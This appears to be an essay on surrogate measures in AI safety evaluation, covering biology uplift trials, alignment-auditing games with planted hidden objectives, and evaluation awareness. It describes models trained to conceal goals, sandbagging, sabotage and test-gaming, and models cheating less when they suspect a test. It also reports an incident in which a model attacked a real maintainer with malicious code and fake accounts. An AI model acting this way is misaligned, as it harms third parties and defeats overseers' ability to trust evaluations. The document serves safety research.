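Some of the benchmarks have also become too easy. LAB-Bench (2024) tests practical research skills such as reading figures and correcting laboratory instructions. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models have come close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, and adds more than 1,900 much harder tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data to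 make them more realistic, because the tidy figures in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. But harder or more realistic questions still don't show what a novice could do with the answers.

### Novices with AI at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of computer-based biology tasks to 57 novices. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task. Everyone could search the web, and people working with AI could also use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

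Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Of the novices with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

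The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices could apparently have gained more by accepting the models' answers, but most had no way to tell which answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28%, but the best model alone scored only 21%. A model's score alone can therefore be higher or lower than what a person would score using it.

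### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not representative of the public.

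An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The investigators blocked chatbots for the internet group. Four people in that group reported using AI occasionally anyway, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

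Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. They picked what they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved this. The table gives the results for each task. A risk ratio above 1 means that a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

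| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
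| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

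AI had a clearer effect on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model of each task, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit, but its data are also consistent with no benefit or with more than double the chance of success.

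The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

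### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the larger effect in the computer-based study. Low statistical power can't explain the whole gap either. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a 3.5-fold increase in success at the core laboratory tasks. With an increase that large, about 18 people in the AI group would have completed them, and only four did.

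The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

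However, some participants failed because the AI gave them bad advice before they started the physical work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' AI conversations and lab notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

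But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 whose attempt could have worked, and 12 of 29 is 41%, about twice the original 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 31 might have failed in the laboratory even with good advice. Still, the AI group did no better than the internet group at this task, so wrong advice may have canceled out whatever help the AI gave.

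How people used the AI may matter too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have revealed a problem that a novice couldn't describe. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. In the computer-based study, AI helped in seven of the eight task sets. In the eighth, which was about designing the same general kind of procedure that the laboratory trial modeled, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. If they are right about the paper, uplift depends partly on how much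 people can find without AI, and the internet group in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to search.

### Choosing a harmless task

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how hard it is to design a harmless task that can reveal uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance could easily produce such a difference, and staff helped participants who got stuck.

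Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost no one can complete without AI, since otherwise there is little room for improvement. The core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues nearly met this condition, but they were so hard that few people completed them with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier part. Hong and colleagues required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the virus task could provide little information about people who had failed to grow cells.

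The task must also resemble what the real threat would involve. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are, then checking whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on others like it. It suggests an R-squared above 0.25 on new tasks as a minimum, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.5. Even with a much stronger correlation, researchers would still have to assume that the pattern among harmless tasks extends to dangerous ones.

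### Stronger models since the trial

The trial tested mid-2025 models, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in August, near the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, or of what people could achieve with specialized biology tools. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and coped better with poorly written questions. They conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. But better advice is itself a surrogate for success in the laboratory, since participants might still fail at the physical work.

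Large trials can't keep up with new models, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from past uplift studies and run a new human trial only for spot checks or when the prediction passed some threshold. Like other forms of trial-level surrogacy, this method needs many past studies. The laboratory trial would be hard to include even as one data point, because its participants switched freely between models and its result can't be matched to any single model's scores.

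### From test results to release decisions

A developer can use an easy test to rule out danger even if the test can't establish it. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so a low score is some reason to release the model without special safeguards. A high score removes that reason but doesn't show that a novice could use the model's knowledge, since the best models of mid-2025 outscored virologists but did not significantly improve novices' success in the laboratory.

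A low score is reassuring only if the test draws out everything the model can do. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, because the testers wrote poor prompts, or because it detects the test and underperforms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that connecting a model to other software can give it abilities it lacks on its own. A developer therefore has to test the strongest version that someone could plausibly assemble for misuse.

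This one-sided use explains why being unable to rule out danger was enough for several developers to add safeguards in 2025. A missing safeguard could contribute to mass deaths, which is far worse than an unnecessary one inconveniencing biologists by blocking their legitimate questions. Regulators who approved the heart-rhythm drugs used a surrogate the other way, treating a good result as enough evidence to proceed. A developer who releases a model because of a low score takes a similar risk.

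Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons, and that the uplift it found contributed to its decision to apply a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic has reported its results as an uplift ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend as the main measure:

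uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 between the success rates with and without AI as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern. But the ratio doesn't show how many more people succeed. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5 and four more people in a hundred succeed. If it raises the rate from 20% to 60%, the ratio is only 3, but 40 more in a hundred succeed. The ratio also becomes infinite if no one succeeds without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a trial with ten people in each group, however, a single success with AI and none without would make the ratio infinite, and that could easily happen by chance.

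They also want researchers to stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A developer should instead decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and test whether the data exclude anything larger. In the laboratory trial's primary result, the confidence interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models therefore depends on how much uplift a developer considers acceptable.

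Amazon's own study shows how much a decision can depend on the chosen criterion. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with minimal scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked with a model from the start, some worked without one, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

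By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four domains. But when Gupta and colleagues tested whether it made people's plans materially better than plans written with public tools alone, they confirmed an effect only for radiological attacks. They treat expert-level instructions as a screening signal that calls for further study, and only a material improvement in plans as a confirmed finding. The radiological finding still concerns written plans, which no one tried to carry out.

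Companies do not agree on where to draw the line. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, while Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert promises like these into a common unit:

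expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any number. An uplift trial also can't measure every factor in the formula. It assigns people to attempt a task, so it can estimate the probability of success but not how many people would choose to try. If AI doubled the chance of success and tripled the number of people who tried, expected harm would rise sixfold, but the trial would detect only the doubling.

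Without data on real misuse, experts have to judge how uplift in the laboratory relates to the risk of real-world harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

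## Models with planted flaws in place of naturally misaligned ones

In a laboratory trial, staff can see whether a participant has grown cells. An alignment audit, in which investigators search a model for hidden goals or unwanted behavior, has no such visible outcome. If the investigators find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something. To measure how often they miss something, researchers would need a collection of models known to be secretly misaligned, and no agreed collection exists. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that natural cases of a model withholding what it knows are limited.

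Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that other people can test whether their methods find it. The ideal reference is the share of naturally misaligned models that an audit would catch, and the surrogate is the share of model organisms that it catches.

A developer who can't tell whether a particular model is safe can still test its auditors by having them look for a flaw that a colleague planted. Rocket builders do something similar when they test parts in pressure chambers and wind tunnels, because they can't launch a rocket every time they change a valve. The auditing test works only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. If every planted flaw had a short trigger phrase, a tool that only searched for short phrases would score very well.

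### Anthropic's game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. For a game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever gets high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Anthropic then trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated, and three received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

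In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025), first author on the paper about the game, later listed the model's strengths and oddities. The model could state its goal but normally wouldn't, and some of its bad behavior followed from the goal without anyone training it in directly. Auditors could use any method they liked and still lose. However, so much unusual training had made the model less coherent than anything a company would release. Some of its training documents also more or less stated the objective, so an auditor who found one would immediately understand most of what was wrong with the model. Auditors of a naturally misaligned model can't count on finding such a description in the training data.

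The model took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, although Marks estimated that another would take 1.5 to 3. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes using AI agents as players instead. A single agent won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may not be representative because the researchers had developed the agent on the same game. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviors planted in other models, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

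### How AuditBench builds and scores its models

AuditBench contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues built each model in three steps:

1. They planted the behavior by fine-tuning. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior.
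2. They trained the model not to confess. An automated system tried to extract confessions, and the model then learned from rewritten answers that gave nothing away. For half of the models, a stronger version of this training also penalized the original confessions.
3. They checked that the behavior had survived, using 50 scenarios designed to bring it out.

The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. At the end it writes down ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the planted behavior:

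success rate = runs with at least one matching guess ÷ all runs

The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Text completion has the model continue a plain document outside the chat format, user imitation has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to start with chosen words.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
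|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User imitation, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

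How the researchers planted the flaw mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw readily writes more such documents. Much of text completion's lead in the table may therefore come from how the researchers planted the flaws.

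A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the audit. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that researchers can label. In a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, they surfaced features about competitive programming. The auditing agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. How informative a tool's output looks is a poor surrogate for whether the audit succeeds.

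*Introspection Adapters* (April 2026) presents a small add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and reports better results on AuditBench than any earlier method, including those that use the model's internals. But when Kutsyk and Zieliński tried the adapters on seven other planted behaviors in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own add-on detected all seven, though it needs the data on which the model was fine-tuned.

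### Games that include harmless models

AuditBench's success rate doesn't account for false alarms, since every model in it is flawed and wrong guesses aren't penalized. An agent could list nine imaginary problems alongside the real one and still be scored as successful. A developer who delayed a release for each imaginary problem would soon stop listening to the auditors.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, that did count false alarms. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid abilities during tests, and three were harmless but had distracting quirks. The auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two of five right, still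 worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Anthropic's auditors did better against an easier target. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work but not to conceal it, and added two benign versions. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but they did not stand out in a summary of about 2,100 conversations.

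The scores alone did not identify every saboteur because all five models behaved strangely, including the benign ones. They would have done so if the benign models had been as well behaved as the Claude models that customers use. The audit would then have looked better, but the agent might only have been detecting that a model had gone through odd training. An auditing game therefore needs harmless models that have had similar training, just as a drug trial needs a placebo that looks like the drug.

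### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some planted flaws leave marks that have little to do with misalignment. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They fed random web text to each model and to the version from before the fine-tuning, and calculated for each of the first five tokens

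trace = average over 10,000 texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

None of the text was related to the planted behavior. Yet when researchers translated the trace from a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they got words such as "culinary". Adding the trace to a model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms, using at most five questions to the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, using 50 questions. The first agent also got specific details right for 30% of the model organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

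The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by representing cakes whatever it is reading. When Minder, Dumas and colleagues removed the trace, three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A flaw that arose during such training would probably be much harder to find this way.

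Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes the traces, but the models also learn the false facts less well. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the general topic. In AuditBench, among models with the weaker training against confession, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. Mixing may help explain this difference, because half of the conversation-trained models' fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation.

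Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to underperform may make the flaw harder to detect than one that arises by accident. A model that had worked out its own reasons for hiding an ability might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to attempts to elicit the ability. Conversely, Finke and colleagues warn that if a planted flaw is trivial to elicit, success against it shows only that the model organism was weak.

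### Censored models as a more natural test

The closest thing to a comparison with unplanted flaws uses Chinese open-weight models, whose developers trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or to give false answers about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods bring out the truth.

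The results only partly match those from planted flaws. Having the censored models continue plain text outside the chat format worked well, as it had in AuditBench. Earlier work on planted secrets had reported success with user imitation, but here it made the models' answers less honest. Sparse autoencoders showed no clear benefit, and no method eliminated false answers.

However, an AuditBench agent has to discover an unknown behavior, while Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects the models would lie about. The models' developers also added the censorship deliberately, even if they weren't building a test for auditors, so it may not resemble a goal that a model acquires by accident.

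Marks suggests using flaws that companies discovered only after release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Researchers could test whether auditors given the withdrawn model find the problem. Such a test would come closer to the ideal reference, but it could include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, which might exclude well-hidden goals.

### A score for auditing research

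Despite these problems, Marks argues that auditing researchers should have a metric to improve. People who design neural network architectures can check whether a new design predicts text better for the same computation. Alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress, so they rely on the opinions of a few prominent people and struggle to tell which projects are worth continuing. Marks proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of testbeds. He adds that the testbeds needed for this don't exist yet and will have to change as AI changes.

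The researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in the comments. In his view, great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which often can't be scored against the old ones. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the problems in biology that Darwin's theory would solve. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that they will optimize someone else's proxy instead. He argues that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they lead people astray.

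Marks agreed with Ngo about bad metrics but replied that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad. He argued that insight and measurement are compatible, because a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem no one else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945. He added that if Ngo objects to setting problems in advance, that objection applies with or without a numerical score, and Ngo should explain what is wrong with auditing games in particular.

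Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, was most concerned that the testbeds would differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that worried him most. Questioning current models works well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he didn't expect it to work on the systems he feared. Fabien Roger thought that most of the difficulty and value lay in building good model organisms. He expected a given method to succeed almost always or almost never against any one of them, which would make small gains in an average score unimportant.

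AuditBench partly supports both positions. It gives repeatable scores that separate useful tools from useless ones, as Marks hoped, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. To settle the matter, researchers would need to treat each tool as an intervention and show trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many tools, a gain on planted flaws predicts a gain on natural ones. The censored models provide a handful of rough comparisons. Until there are more, a rising score could mean that researchers are fitting their tools to the testbed, much as a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

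### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

AuditBench's main results all come from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Outside researchers often have to study open models because the companies with leading models don't let them examine the internals. They then hope that their explanation of the open model also holds for the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether it does, using eleven models from four families, including GPT-4o and a Gemini model.

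Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they calculated how strongly a model favored "yes", then removed one sentence at a time to see how much the answer depended on it:

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

importance of a sentence = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

Suppose two models both give log-odds of 2. Removing the first sentence lowers only the first model's log-odds to 0, and removing the second sentence lowers only the second model's to 0. Their original answers are the same, but an explanation of one model would be wrong about the other.

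Across pairs of models, the median R-squared was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the importance of sentences. When the researchers removed single words instead of whole sentences, the R-squared for importance fell to 0.17. Random variation explains little of the disagreement over sentences, since repeated measurements gave an R-squared of at least 0.91.

The gap comes partly from pooling questions whose right answer is "yes" with those whose right answer is "no". Good models give high log-odds on the first group and low log-odds on the second, so the right answer makes any two of them agree. Among "yes" questions, agreement was 0.50 on log-odds and 0.43 on importance. Among "no" questions, it was 0.41 and 0.43. On questions that both models got right, agreement was higher on importance than on log-odds. Similar predictions are therefore weak evidence of similar reasons, but this doesn't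 mean that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

Similar internals were no better evidence. Attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each part of its input, agreed closely among the open models (median R-squared of 0.90) but explained less than 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered to the answer.

An open model can still be a useful stand-in for some questions. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Guessing was right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An auditor can tell the two kinds of case apart using Qwen alone, but needs probabilities from the closed model to measure the success rates. Chlenski and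 colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't provide these probabilities.

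## Behavior under test in place of behavior in deployment

Even an auditor with full access to the right model sees only how it behaves during the audit. The ideal reference is a record of how often the model misbehaves in real use, but that record doesn't exist yet when a developer must decide whether to release the model. Developers therefore put the model in test scenarios and use its rate of misbehavior there as a surrogate.

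This surrogate has an unusual weakness because the model may recognize the test. A patient's cholesterol is the same whether or not the patient knows what the blood sample is for. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, compares the problem to the case of Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests but turned out to have been doping throughout his career. If a change in training makes a model deceive less often in tests, the model may have become more honest, become better at deception, or learned to be honest only where deception would get caught.

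Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that it is in a test. How much it distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test and on how differently it then behaves:

test rate = (share of cases with suspicion × misbehavior rate with suspicion) + (share without × rate without)

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects 10% of the test cases, its misbehavior rate on the test is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%. A new version has the same rates with and without suspicion but suspects 90% of the test cases, so its test rate is 2.9%. This is about six times lower, yet the new version is no safer, because both versions misbehave in 20% of cases in deployment, where neither suspects a test. If suspicion did not affect behavior, the test rate would be accurate however often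 the model suspected a test.

### How often models suspect a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers at OpenAI measured awareness. They compared GPT-5.2's conversations with real ChatGPT users to its transcripts from ordinary safety and capability tests.

| What researchers counted | Real conversations | Ordinary tests |
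|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that it may be in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The top row measures an ability, and the other two measure what the model wrote without being asked. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, but it mentioned that it might be in a test much less often while working.

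Newer models more often mention that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested or acted differently as a result.

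Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report it published with the model, uses a stricter measure. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticizes the system card for giving almost no information about how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behavior. A model would score 6 or more whether it called off an attack because it suspected a test or went ahead because it assumed nothing was real.

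### Changing what the model believes

To learn whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, the researcher has to change the model's belief and leave the rest of the scenario alone, much as a drug trial assigns treatment at random. Comparing transcripts in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't is not enough. The model may become suspicious mainly in the most contrived scenarios, and those may encourage misbehavior more or less than the others do.

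peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple version with Claude Fable 5.2, which shares a system card with Mythos 5.2. The task was a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line at the start, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

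peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the chart covers a single environment. Besides giving the model information, the line may have reminded it to behave well. The 34% rate may not be that of an unsuspecting model, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of those runs anyway.

A second observation in the same post fits the worry about tests better than the chart does. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's honeypot benchmark, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 did exploit an accidental loophole in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression is that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 has mostly stopped falling for recognizable traps.

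### AISI's replay of the July 2026 incident

A model can also justify bad behavior by concluding that its environment is not real. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

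During that run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were part of the exercise, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*) tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code.

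On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the response to every command, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

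The edits about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers but did not stop it from continuing the attack. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

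The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were poor. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training process.

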